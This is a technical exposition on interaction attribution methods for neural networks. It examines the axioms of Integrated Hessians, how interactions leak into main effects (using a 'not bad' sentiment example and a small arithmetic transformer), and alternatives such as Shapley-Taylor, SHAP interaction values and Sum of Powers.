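Integrated Hessians (IH) divides the score for "not bad" into +0.375 for "not", −1.125 for "bad" and +1.75 for the pair. Many other sets of three numbers also add up to 1, so an analyst needs a reason to report these. Janizek and colleagues justify IH with axioms, which are properties they think every interaction method should have for any model and input. As before, $\phi_i$ is the Integrated Gradients (IG) attribution of feature $i$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the entry that an interaction method gives to features $i$ and $j$.

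### Completeness

Interaction completeness requires all the entries to add up to the change in output from baseline to input:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Janizek and colleagues argue that without this axiom, it would be unclear how to interpret the size of an interaction. The axiom rules out the input Hessian, whose entries for "terrible" and "awful" were all zero even though the logit had fallen by 3.

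Self-completeness requires that if a feature has no interactions ($\Gamma_{ij} = 0$ for every $j \neq i$), its main effect $\Gamma_{ii}$ must equal its whole IG attribution $\phi_i$. This rules out diagonals that contain only curvature, as in SmoothHess.

Both properties follow from the completeness of IG, which has a short proof. Sarpong and Commey write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha\Delta)$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum over features of $\Delta_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this slope over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shows that $f(x) - f(x')$ equals the sum of the IG attributions.

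IH applies IG to the function $\phi_i$, so the same result holds with $\phi_i$ in place of $f$:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = \phi_i(x)$$

The term $\phi_i(x')$ disappears because an attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero at the baseline. Each row therefore sums to the feature's IG attribution. Moving the off-diagonal entries to the other side gives

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \sum_{j\neq i}\Gamma_{ij}(x)$$

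and self-completeness is the case in which the last sum is zero. Adding up all the rows gives $\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$, which is interaction completeness.

The proof depends little on what is special about IH, since it would also work if the second step used another complete attribution method instead of IG. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that the rows of several interaction methods sum to first-order attributions in this way. For one of them, Sum of Powers, those attributions are also IG's, so an analyst can't identify IH by its row sums.

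### Sensitivity, invariance, linearity and symmetry

Interaction sensitivity applies when only two features, $i$ and $j$, differ from the baseline and the output changes. The change must then come entirely from these two:

$$\Gamma_{ii} + \Gamma_{jj} + 2\Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x')$$

All entries that involve other features must be zero. In text, this stops a method from crediting padding tokens that are the same in the input and the baseline. For a two-word review, the equation reduces to interaction completeness, so it doesn't help divide the score between the words and the pair.

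Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to get the same matrix, so $\Gamma_{ij}(x; f) = \Gamma_{ij}(x; g)$ if $f = g$ everywhere. This rules out Neural Interaction Detection, a method that reads interactions from the weights of a network's first layer. Doubling those weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's weights changes the first layer but not the function.

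IH satisfies this axiom for smooth networks, but replacing ReLU with SoftPlus breaks it, because $\tfrac12\mathrm{SoftPlus}_c(2z)$ equals $\mathrm{SoftPlus}_{2c}(z)$, not $\mathrm{SoftPlus}_c(z)$. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after the replacement. For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with $c = 1$, the off-diagonal entry is about 0.06 with the original weights and 0.10 when the input weights are doubled and the output weight is halved. With $c = 10$, the two values are nearly equal (0.169 and 0.172).

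Linearity concerns weighted combinations of models:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x; af + bg) = a\,\Gamma_{ij}(x; f) + b\,\Gamma_{ij}(x; g)$$

The linearity axiom lets an analyst explain the average of two classifiers' logits by averaging their explanation matrices. It rules out methods that square their results, such as ArchDetect. ArchDetect squares a comparison of four scores, so doubling the logit would quadruple the interaction values.

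Symmetry preservation applies to two features $x_i$ and $x_j$ if swapping them never changes the model's output and they are equal to each other in both the input and the baseline. It requires them to interact equally with any other feature $k$, so $\Gamma_{ki} = \Gamma_{kj}$. This rules out, for example, a method whose values depend on the order in which it processes the features.

Janizek and colleagues state this for "any feature", which is too broad, because $k$ could then be $i$ itself and the axiom would require $\Gamma_{ii} = \Gamma_{ij}$. IH violates that requirement on the additive model $x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0. The paper's argument requires $\phi_k$ to be symmetric in $i$ and $j$, which is true only when $k$ is a third feature.

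The last axiom, interaction symmetry, requires that $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$. IH satisfies it when the second derivatives are continuous, because the order of differentiation then doesn't matter. The axiom rules out methods in which "not" can affect the attribution of "bad" by a different amount than "bad" affects the attribution of "not".

### A free parameter

The function $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, is enough to show that these axioms leave a choice. The output rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives each feature 1/2. Now take any number $c$ and fill in the matrix as follows:

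$$\begin{pmatrix} c & \tfrac12 - c \\ \tfrac12 - c & c \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to 1/2, as IG requires, and the whole matrix sums to 1. The matrix is symmetric, and it treats the two features alike. IH has $c = 1/4$, but nothing in these conditions favours that value. (The overly broad version of symmetry preservation would, since it requires $c = \tfrac12 - c$, but IH doesn't satisfy that version.)

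One might hope that the axioms would rule out other values of $c$ once a method had to work for every function. They don't. Let $D$ be the matrix with the IG attributions on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. It satisfies all seven axioms, even though it never reports an interaction for any model. Mixing it with IH in fixed proportions,

$$(1-t)\,\Gamma^{\mathrm{IH}} + t\,D,$$

gives another method that satisfies all seven, for any number $t$. On $x_1x_2$ this method has $c = (1+t)/4$, so every value of $c$ belongs to some method that works for all smooth functions.

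For "not bad", with its stand-alone effects of −0.5 and −2 and its interaction of 3.5, the choice of $c$ has large consequences.

| $c$ | "not" | "bad" | Pair (both entries) | Meaning of the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −2 | +3.5 | effect of the word alone |
| 1/4 (IH) | +0.375 | −1.125 | +1.75 | ¾ effect alone, ¼ effect beside the other word |
| 1/2 | +1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | average of the two effects |
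| 1 | +3 | +1.5 | −3.5 | effect beside the other word |

All four rows sum to 1. "Not" has a negative main effect in one row and a positive one in the other three, and the interaction is positive, zero or negative depending on the row. With $c = 1$, the main effects measure how much each word changes the score when the other is already there, which is a reasonable thing to ask. With $c = 1/2$, they are the averages that Yates used for fertilisers. IH's weights of three quarters and one quarter are harder to connect to a question someone would ask about a review.

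Janizek and colleagues define a feature's main effect as what remains of its IG attribution after subtracting its interactions. This definition fits every row of the table, because the remainder changes with the choice of interaction.

Using IG for the second step as well as the first fixes $c$ at 1/4. Anyone who accepts IG for dividing a score may see no reason to divide an attribution differently. That supports constructing the matrix this way, but the axioms for the finished matrix don't require it. Sarpong and Commey cite Theorem 1 of *Explaining Explanations* for the uniqueness of IH, but that theorem bounds the number of interpolation points for a SoftPlus unit. The mixtures above rule out any proof of uniqueness from the seven axioms.

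In their appendix, Janizek and colleagues compare methods by the axioms they satisfy. The Shapley-Taylor index, which has $c = 0$ on this example, matches IH on completeness, sensitivity, invariance, symmetry and linearity. They consider the link between IH's interactions and its attributions an advantage, but call the choice "subjective". Baniecki and colleagues have since proved that Shapley-Taylor also has such a link, since a feature's own value plus half of each of its pair values equals its Shapley value.

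### A test for pure interactions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, propose an axiom that determines $c$, called the baseline test for interactions. It applies to pure interactions, which are functions that depend on every feature in a group and are zero whenever any of those features is at its baseline value. For example, $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction when both baselines are zero. The axiom requires a method to assign a pure interaction to the whole group and nothing to any smaller group inside it. A method that reports single features and pairs must therefore assign zero main effects to $x_1x_2$, so $c = 0$.

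The reasoning is that a feature at its baseline value is absent. If $x_1$ doesn't change the output while $x_2$ is absent, then $x_1$ has no effect by itself, and a method shouldn't assign it a main effect. IH violates this requirement because it gives each feature a main effect of 1/4.

A defender of IH could keep the number but stop calling it a "main effect", as long as readers understood it as a share of an IG attribution and not as the effect of a word alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also concede that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable. Whether a function is a pure interaction also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey move the baseline for $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which changes the IG attributions at $(1,1)$ from 1/2 each to 0 and 1. Relative to the new baseline, the same function is $x_2 + (x_1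 - 1)x_2$, so $x_2$ has an effect of its own.

### The only full decomposition

When a method reports a value for every possible group of features, the baseline test and three milder axioms leave exactly one answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove this for models with continuous inputs, using these conditions:

- Completeness: the values of all nonempty groups add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Null feature: a group gets zero if it contains a feature that the function doesn't depend on.
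- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group gets zero from a function $g$, adding $g$ to $f$ leaves the group's value for $f$ unchanged.
- Baseline test: a group gets zero if the function stays constant whenever all the features outside the group are at baseline.

The proof starts with single features and moves up to larger groups. For a group $S$, let $f_S$ be $f$ with every feature outside $S$ held at baseline. The difference $f - f_S$ is zero whenever the features outside $S$ are at baseline, so by the baseline test $S$ has value zero for $f - f_S$. By the third condition, $S$ then has the same value for $f$ as for $f_S$.

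For "not" alone, $f_S$ is $-0.5a$. This function depends only on "not", so every other group gets zero from it, and completeness leaves −0.5 for "not". The same steps give −2 for "bad". For the pair, $f_S$ is the whole function, which changes by 1, and subtracting −0.5 and −2 leaves 3.5. Larger groups work the same way, because the new group's value is the only unknown at each step.

The result is the Möbius coefficient of each group. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat this coefficient as a function of the input, which they call the synergy function, and prove that any model can be written as a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way. On a two-word review, IH satisfies the other three conditions, so its split differs from this one only because of the baseline test.

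The theorem doesn't extend to a word-by-word matrix for a longer sentence. Such a matrix has no entries for three-word interactions, and the baseline test for pairwise methods only covers pure interactions of one or two features. Two methods can therefore pass the test and still split $x_1x_2x_3$ differently at $(1,1,1)$. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair, while a corrected version of IH that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose gives 2/9 to each pair and 1/9 to each single feature.

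### The baseline test conflicts with the other axioms

Adding the baseline test to the seven axioms creates a contradiction if the rows must still sum to IG attributions. An example from Baniecki and colleagues, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, shows the problem. At $(1,1)$, IG gives $x_1$ its own effect of 1 plus 1/3 of the interaction, and gives $x_2$ the other 2/3. The split is unequal because $x_2$ is squared.

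If the main effects contain no interaction, they are 1 and 0. The off-diagonal entry must then make up the rest of each row, which is 1/3 in the first row and 2/3 in the second. Interaction symmetry requires these two entries to be equal. They were equal for $x_1x_2$ only because both features have the same exponent.

The second network for "not bad", where the interaction was $3.5a^2b$ instead of $3.5ab$, has the same problem. If the main effects included none of the interaction, the off-diagonal entries would be 2.33 in the row for "not" and 1.17 in the row for "bad".

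An analyst has to give up one of three requirements: the baseline test, interaction symmetry, or rows that sum to IG attributions. IH does not satisfy the baseline test. Baniecki and colleagues give up symmetry and treat the unequal entries as directional, showing how much each feature influences the other's attribution. An analyst who keeps both the test and symmetry has to split the pair's total equally, and the rows then sum to Shapley values instead of IG attributions.

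### Rules for monomials

Another theorem in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reduces choosing a method to choosing how it treats monomials, which are products of powers such as $x_1x_2^2$, with each variable measured from the baseline. A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of monomials with fixed coefficients. If a method is linear, and its values for the first terms of the series approach its values for the function as terms are added, then its values for monomials determine its values for the function.

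Two linear, continuous methods that agree on every monomial are the same method. By linearity, a method's value for a finite sum of monomials is the sum of its values for each monomial, and the continuity condition extends this to the full series.

IG divides a monomial among its features in proportion to their exponents, which is where the 1/3 and 2/3 came from. IH uses products of those shares, so its 1/4 is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12$. The Shapley value ignores exponents and divides equally. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the total and the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal division intuitively wrong because $x_1$ plainly matters more in the formula. But if an analyst had recorded $x_1^{100}$ as the feature, IG would also divide equally, for a model with the same outputs.

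The theorem is stated for analytic functions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the Taylor series of such a function converges over the whole input region. This isn't true of the sigmoid function, which converts a logit into a probability. It is analytic everywhere, but its series around 0 converges only between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The conclusion still holds for IG and IH because they use only first and second derivatives, and other polynomials can approximate any smooth function together with those derivatives on a bounded region.

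Linearity and continuity thus allow a separate choice of split for each combination of exponents, and $c$ is the choice for $x_1x_2$. The baseline test determines the split for all monomials with one or two features, except for how to divide a pair's total between its two entries. It does not constrain how a pairwise method splits monomials with three or more features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, because different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different methods, and they recommend choosing one to suit the application.

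## Why does part of an interaction end up in the main effects?

On the function $x_1x_2$, Integrated Hessians (IH) gives each feature a main effect of 1/4, although neither feature changes the output by itself. This is an example of leakage, where part of a pure interaction appears in the main effects of the features involved. IH's values for monomials determine its values for any smooth function, so the source of leakage is easiest to see in a single monomial.

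### How IH divides a monomial

Integrated Gradients (IG) gives feature $i$ the share $m_i/|m|$ of a monomial with exponents $m_1, m_2, \dots$, where $|m|$ is the sum of the exponents and every variable is measured from the baseline. For $x_1x_2^2$, the exponents are 1 and 2, so $|m| = 3$. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the monomial equals $t^{|m|}$ times its final value. Its slope with respect to $x_i$, multiplied by the distance $x_i$, is $m_i t^{|m|-1}$ times the final value. IG averages this product along the path, and the average of $t^{|m|-1}$ is $1/|m|$, so the share is $m_i/|m|$.

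This attribution is the same monomial again, multiplied by a constant. The second application of IG therefore divides it in the same proportions, and the shares multiply. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the resulting rule, in which $x^m$ is the value of the monomial at the input:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \left(\frac{m_i}{|m|}\right)^2 x^m, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} + \Gamma_{ji} = \frac{2m_im_j}{|m|^2}\,x^m$$

The shares are also probabilities of drawing labelled balls from a bag. The bag holds $m_i$ balls labelled $i$ for each feature $i$, and we draw two balls with replacement. The main effect of feature $i$ is the probability of drawing $i$ twice, and the share of the pair $i, j$ is the probability of drawing one $i$ and one $j$ in either order. For $x_1x_2$, the bag holds one ball of each kind, so each main effect is 1/4 and the pair's share is 1/2.

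With two features in the bag, the chance of drawing one of each is at most one half, so IH puts at least half of any two-feature monomial into the main effects. If the exponents are very unequal, as in $x_1^{100}x_2$, the pair gets 2%. The main effects get a smaller share of monomials with many features. For a product of ten different words, they get 10% in total, and each of the 45 pairs gets 2%.

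Baniecki and colleagues illustrate leakage with $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ and a zero baseline. The first term involves only $x_1$, so all of it stays in that feature's main effect. IH divides the second term by the rule above, which gives these values at $(1,1)$:

| | Stand-alone effect | IG attribution | IH main effect | Each off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

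When $x_1$ is absent, $x_2$ has no effect on the output. But its main effect is 0.44, twice as large as either off-diagonal entry, so someone viewing the matrix as a heatmap would probably conclude that $x_2$ acts mostly by itself.

### The second step moves both features

According to Baniecki and colleagues, the leakage occurs because IH varies both features together when it divides an attribution. For $x_1x_2$, the IG attribution of $x_1$ is $\phi_1 = \tfrac12x_1x_2$. The second step divides the rise of $\phi_1$, from 0 at the baseline to 1/2 at the input, between the two features. Because $x_1$ is also absent at that baseline, it rises along with $x_2$ and gets half of the credit, 1/4, as its main effect.

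Suppose instead that $x_1$ stayed at its real value during the second step and only $x_2$ moved. Then $\phi_1$ would rise from 0 at $(1,0)$ to 1/2 at $(1,1)$, entirely because of $x_2$. The main effect of $x_1$ would be the starting value, 0. Some methods that avoid leakage work this way.

The integral formula for the diagonal entry also shows the cause. The formula has a first-derivative term and a curvature term. The function $x_1x_2$ has no curvature in $x_1$ alone, so the entire main effect comes from the first-derivative term. The slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$. A stand-alone effect would use this slope with $x_2$ absent, where it is zero, but IH uses it at points where $x_2$ is partly present. Under IH's weights for first derivatives, $x_2$ is on average 1/4 present.

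Interactions can also leak into main effects when a method doesn't use gradients. The Shapley value switches features on and off in every possible order and averages the changes in output. Applying it again to its own output splits the interaction in $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ into four equal parts, two of which end up in the main effects. Baniecki and colleagues prove that applying the Shapley value twice in this way is the same as a decomposition that Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr proposed in 2001 for dividing a player's value in a game among all the players. It leaks for the same reason as IH, because the second step also varies the feature whose value it divides.

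### Main effects in "not bad"

IH splits the product term in "not bad", $3.5ab$, into four equal parts of 0.875 and adds one part to each word's main effect. This changes the main effect of "bad" from −2 to −1.125 and that of "not" from −0.5 to +0.375, so "not" changes sign. With a product interaction, a word's main effect changes sign when the interaction has the opposite sign to the word's stand-alone effect and is more than four times as large. The interaction would have to exceed 2 for "not" and 8 for "bad". Sign changes are most likely for words that do little alone and mainly change the meaning of their neighbours. If "not" had no stand-alone effect and the other three scores were the same, the interaction would be 3 and IH would still give "not" a main effect of +0.75.

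The four scores do not determine how much of the interaction ends up in the main effects. The second network for "not bad" has the same scores but an interaction of $3.5a^2b$. Its main effects are +1.06 for "not" and −1.61 for "bad", and each off-diagonal entry is +0.78. The two networks give the same score to every version of the review that a person could type, yet the main effect of "not" is almost three times as large in one as in the other.

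How much of an interaction ends up in the main effects also depends on how many times the analyst applies IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a version of IH that applies IG $k$ times and reports values for groups of up to $k$ features. In terms of the bag, this means drawing $k$ balls and crediting the group of features drawn. For a product of two words, the chance of drawing the same word every time halves with each extra draw.

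| Applications of IG | "not" | "bad" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IG) | +1.25 | −0.25 | none |
| 2 (IH) | +0.375 | −1.125 | +1.75 |
| 3 | −0.0625 | −1.5625 | +2.625 |
| 4 | −0.281 | −1.781 | +3.063 |
| no limit | −0.5 | −2 | +3.5 |

The main effect of "not" is positive after two applications and negative after three, even with the same classifier, sentence and baseline. As the number of draws grows, every feature in a monomial is eventually drawn, so the whole monomial is assigned to the full group of its features. The values then approach the Möbius coefficients, which contain no leakage. This is impractical for long sentences, because even a five-word review has 625 entries at the fourth application.

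In longer sentences, a main effect also collects leakage from several interactions at once. If the classifier's function contains only products of different words, each with exponent 1, and $m(S)$ is the Möbius coefficient of the group $S$, the rule gives

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|^2}$$

The sum covers every group that contains word $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of words in the group. The word alone counts in full, each pair counts a quarter, and each triple counts a ninth. A word with no stand-alone effect that takes part in eight pairwise interactions of +0.5 therefore gets a main effect of +1. If four of those interactions were +0.5 and the other four were −0.5, their contributions would cancel and the main effect would be zero, even though the interactions are just as strong.

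### The shape of the interaction matters

Units in real networks typically apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to a weighted sum of inputs rather than multiplying the inputs together. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is a pure interaction over the relevant range, since its output is 0 when either word is missing. When a sharp SoftPlus replaces ReLU, IH assigns a main effect of about 0.33 to each word and about 0.35 to the pair, so nearly two thirds of the output ends up in the main effects.

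More of the interaction ends up in the main effects than for a product because the unit responds to the sum $a + b$, so at its kink it bends as much with respect to $a$ alone as with respect to $a$ and $b$ jointly. The bend in $a$ alone counts towards the main effect of $a$, even though it occurs only because $b$ is partly present. About 0.15 of each main effect comes from first derivatives and 0.17 from this curvature.

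Less of the interaction ends up in the main effects for the saturated review "terrible awful". IH gives the pair +1.79 of the +3 interaction. The other 40% or so goes to the two words, so each has a main effect of −2.39 instead of −3. The pair gets about 60% because the mixed second derivative is nonzero only in the first half of the path, which has about 60% of IH's weight on second derivatives.

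| Form of the interaction | Share in the pair | Share in the main effects |
|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 50% | 50% |
| $a^2b$ | 44% | 56% |
| $a^{100}b$ | 2% | 98% |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, smoothed | 35% | 65% |
| saturation in "terrible awful" | 60% | 40% |

An analyst can't correct for leakage by doubling every pair value, because the right factor differs from one interaction to the next. These differences can also change how pairs rank. For example, a pair that interacts as a product can rank above one that interacts through a ReLU unit, even when the first pair's actual interaction is smaller. The ranking is unchanged when all the interactions in a model have the same form, because leakage then shrinks them by the same factor.

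### The XOR network

For the XOR network with both features on, Janizek and colleagues report main effects of +5.48 and off-diagonal entries of −5.48. They explain that each feature on its own would raise the output and the interaction cancels the rise. The signs support this explanation, but 5.48 is not necessarily the amount by which one feature raises the output.

The simplest XOR function, with an output of $h$ when exactly one feature is on, is

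$$f(a,b) = ha + hb - 2hab$$

With both features on, the Möbius coefficients are $h$ for each feature and $-2h$ for the pair. IH moves a quarter of the $-2h$ into each main effect, which halves each feature's effect to $h/2$ and the pair's total to $-h$. Both splits sum to zero. If the trained network followed this function exactly, its height would be 10.96 rather than 5.48. Unlike this function, the network is flat near the four corners, so the true factor may not be two.

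Both IG attributions are zero here, so each main effect is the negative of the off-diagonal entry beside it. Any one of the four entries therefore determines the other three.

This main effect is not a stand-alone effect, because it depends on whether the second feature is on. With only the first feature on, every term containing $b$ disappears, and IH gives the first feature a main effect of $h$. When the second feature is also on, the first feature's main effect drops to $h/2$. A stand-alone effect would be the same in both cases, since it is defined with the other feature at baseline.

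### How much leakage is unavoidable?

A symmetric matrix whose rows sum to IG attributions can't always avoid leakage, but the choice of off-diagonal entry affects how much there is. For the pure interaction $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, an off-diagonal entry of $c$ leaves main effects of $\tfrac13 - c$ and $\tfrac23 - c$. These can't both be zero, but some values of $c$ misplace less than others. The last column adds up the sizes of the two main effects, ignoring their signs:

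| Off-diagonal entry $c$ | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Total in main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 (IH) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | −1/6 | +1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The smallest possible total is 1/3, the difference between the two IG attributions, and IH exceeds it by 2/9. For $x_1x_2$ the attributions are equal, so $c = 1/2$ gives a symmetric matrix with zero main effects whose rows still sum to IG, but IH leaks half of the interaction into the main effects. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ the minimum is 98%, and IH is very close to it. So when two features enter an interaction evenly, the leakage comes from applying IG twice, not from the symmetry or the row sums. The more unevenly they enter, the more of the leakage would occur in any symmetric matrix with these row sums.

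### Leakage in a trained transformer

All the functions so far were simple formulas, apart from the XOR network. Baniecki and colleagues also looked for leakage in a small transformer, the same type of network as DistilBERT. It has one layer, one attention head and 760 parameters, and they trained it to add or subtract two whole numbers between −9 and 9. Its error was close to zero, including on pairs that were not in the training data.

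Arithmetic is useful here because the correct main effects are known. Training also included a masking token for a missing symbol, and the network learned to predict the average result over the symbols that could fill the masked position. It learned to output 0 when all three positions were masked, so the fully masked input works as a baseline.

If all the numbers from −9 to 9 are equally common, the second number averages zero when it is masked, so it makes no difference on average whether the network adds or subtracts it. The minus sign should therefore have no effect by itself. The second number should also have no effect by itself if additions and subtractions are equally common, because adding and subtracting it cancel on average when the operator is masked. The operator and the second number thus contribute only through their interaction.

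On an input that subtracts −5, IH found the interaction between the minus sign and the −5, but it also gave the minus sign a main effect, which Baniecki and colleagues identify as leakage. Subtracting −5 adds 5 to the result. If the network combined the two tokens as an exact product along the path, IH would assign 2.5 of that 5 to the pair and 1.25 to each token.

Using the masking token makes this stronger evidence than a similar finding with zero embeddings would be. The network had learned to handle masked positions, so an unfamiliar baseline can't explain the minus sign's main effect. But IH also depends on points between the masking token and a real token, and those were still unfamiliar to the network. The comparison shows that leakage occurs in a trained transformer, but it covers only a few example sums, so it doesn't establish how large the leakage usually is. It tells us even less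 about the size in a sentiment classifier, where nobody knows the correct main effects in advance.

### Is leakage an error?

Janizek and colleagues define the diagonal entry as what remains of a word's IG attribution after subtracting its interactions, not as the effect of the word alone. By that definition, +0.375 is the correct value for "not", which has an IG attribution of 1.25 and an interaction of 0.875.

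This number also makes sense under one of the two interpretations that Janizek and colleagues offer for their interaction values, in which an entry explains a feature's importance in terms of another feature. The attribution of "not" is +1.25, the sum of its stand-alone effect of −0.5 and a 1.75 share of the interaction. That share would vanish if either word were missing, so it depends as much on "not" as on "bad". Dividing it equally between the two words is reasonable if the aim is to explain the attribution.

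Janizek and colleagues also interpret the values as the effect of combining two features on the model's output. This is harder to defend, because combining "not" and "bad" changes the logit by 3.5 more than the sum of their separate effects, while IH gives the pair 1.75. They do acknowledge the issue when they describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which ensures that interaction effects are "not improperly credited towards any proper subset" of the features involved. In some models leakage hardly matters. For example, they use the function $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$ when designing an experiment. With all four features equal to 1, the output is 2.1, and IH gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ main effects of only 0.025 each. Both should be zero, but few people would draw a wrong conclusion from such small numbers. Leakage becomes serious when interactions are large compared with stand-alone effects, as they are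 with negation, which is also when an analyst has most reason to want an interaction method.

Measuring the leakage into a word takes little computation. The analyst runs the classifier with only that word present, subtracts the baseline output, and compares the result with the word's diagonal entry. For "not", the result is −0.5 and the diagonal entry is +0.375, a difference of 0.875. A difference near zero is less informative, because leaks from positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out.

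## How do other methods divide the same score?

Several methods avoid the leakage in Integrated Hessians (IH), at least for two words. For "not bad" they all give "not" −0.5, "bad" −2 and the pair +3.5, the same values as the Möbius coefficients. Their results differ when a sentence has three or more words. A method that reports values only for words and pairs has to include three-word interactions in those values, and the methods use different rules to do so.

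### Methods that only need masked inputs

Some methods treat the classifier as a black box. The analyst masks some words by setting them to a baseline, runs the model, and repeats this for other selections of words.

The Möbius split uses a word's stand-alone effect as its main effect. An analyst who reports only the split's values for words and pairs loses completeness, the guarantee that the reported values add up to the score being divided.

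The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the stand-alone effects and changes only the pairs. It repeats the four-way comparison with different words present in the background. If $T$ is the set of background words and $v$ is the output, the comparison for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T)$$

For a sentence of $n$ words, the pair's value is a weighted average over all possible backgrounds:

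$$\mathrm{ST}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

These weights correspond to adding the words one at a time in random order. The background is the set of words already present when the first of $i$ and $j$ is added. With three words, the background is empty in two thirds of the orders and contains the remaining word in the other third.

SHAP interaction values average the same comparisons with different weights:

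$$\mathrm{SI}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{n-2}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

Here the two words enter the random order together, as a single unit, so with three words the third one comes first half of the time. SHAP splits this value equally between the pair's two entries. As in IH, the main effect is a remainder, but of the word's Shapley value $\phi_i$ instead of its Integrated Gradients (IG) attribution:

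$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \tfrac12\sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{SI}_{ij}$$

Faith-Shap fits a regression that predicts the output on masked versions of the sentence, with one coefficient per word, which is its main effect, and one per pair. The prediction for each version is the sum of the coefficients for the words and pairs it contains. It must be exact for the full sentence and the fully masked one, and the method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors on the other versions. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor share some axioms, but Shapley-Taylor adds a rule for where large interactions go, whereas Faith-Shap adds the best-fit requirement.

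### Methods that also use gradients

The corrected version of IH that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose, augmented IH, first gives every word and pair its Möbius coefficient. It then subtracts these parts from the model and applies IH to what is left:

$$\mathrm{IH}^*_T(f) = m_T + \mathrm{IH}_T\Big(f - \sum_{|S|\le 2} m_S\Big)$$

In this formula, $T$ is a word or a pair, and $m_S$ is the Möbius coefficient of the group $S$ as a function of the input. A main effect is the stand-alone effect plus leakage from interactions among three or more words. The correction takes extra computation because the software also has to apply IH to every one-word and two-word version of the sentence.

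Sum of Powers, also by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, doesn't need second derivatives. It compares a word's IG attribution in the full sentence with its attribution when all the other words are at baseline, and uses the Shapley value to divide the difference among those other words. Baniecki and colleagues generalise this step to any attribution method and call the result a meta-attribution. If $\phi_i(S)$ is the attribution of word $i$ when only the words in $S$ are present, the influence of word $j$ on that attribution is

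$$\varphi_{j\to i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{n-2}{|T|}^{-1}\big[\phi_i(T\cup ij) - \phi_i(T\cup i)\big]$$

The main effect is $\phi_i(\{i\})$, the word's attribution when it is the only word present. Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the terms for the two directions, $\varphi_{j\to i} + \varphi_{i\to j}$, gives the Sum of Powers value when $\phi$ is IG and the Shapley-Taylor value when $\phi$ is the Shapley value.

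Because Sum of Powers uses only first derivatives, it works on a ReLU network without smoothing. For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, IG gives each word 0.5 when both are present and 0 when the other is missing. The main effects are therefore 0, and the pair gets the whole output of 1. IH gave the pair only about 0.35, even with SoftPlus.

A meta-attribution has the same faults as the method it is based on. In "not bad", gradient × input, which multiplies the slope at the sentence by the distance from the baseline, attributes +3 to "not" and +1.5 to "bad". The meta-attributions correctly separate these into −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +3.5 for the interaction in each direction. But the four numbers sum to 4.5 instead of 1, because gradient × input counts the interaction twice.

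One token's contribution to another's attribution can differ a lot from the contribution in the other direction, a difference that a symmetric matrix can't show. In the small transformer that adds and subtracts whole numbers, Baniecki and colleagues decomposed the attributions of AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through a transformer's layers. The minus sign contributed +5.38 to the attribution of −5, while −5 contributed −1.95 to the attribution of the minus sign.

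| Method | Main effect of a word | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius split | stand-alone effect | outputs on masked inputs |
| Shapley-Taylor | stand-alone effect | outputs on masked inputs |
| SHAP interaction values | Shapley value minus half of each pair value | outputs on masked inputs |
| Faith-Shap | regression coefficient | outputs on masked inputs |
| Augmented IH | stand-alone effect plus leakage from groups of three or more | masked inputs, first and second derivatives |
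| Sum of Powers | stand-alone effect | masked inputs and first derivatives |
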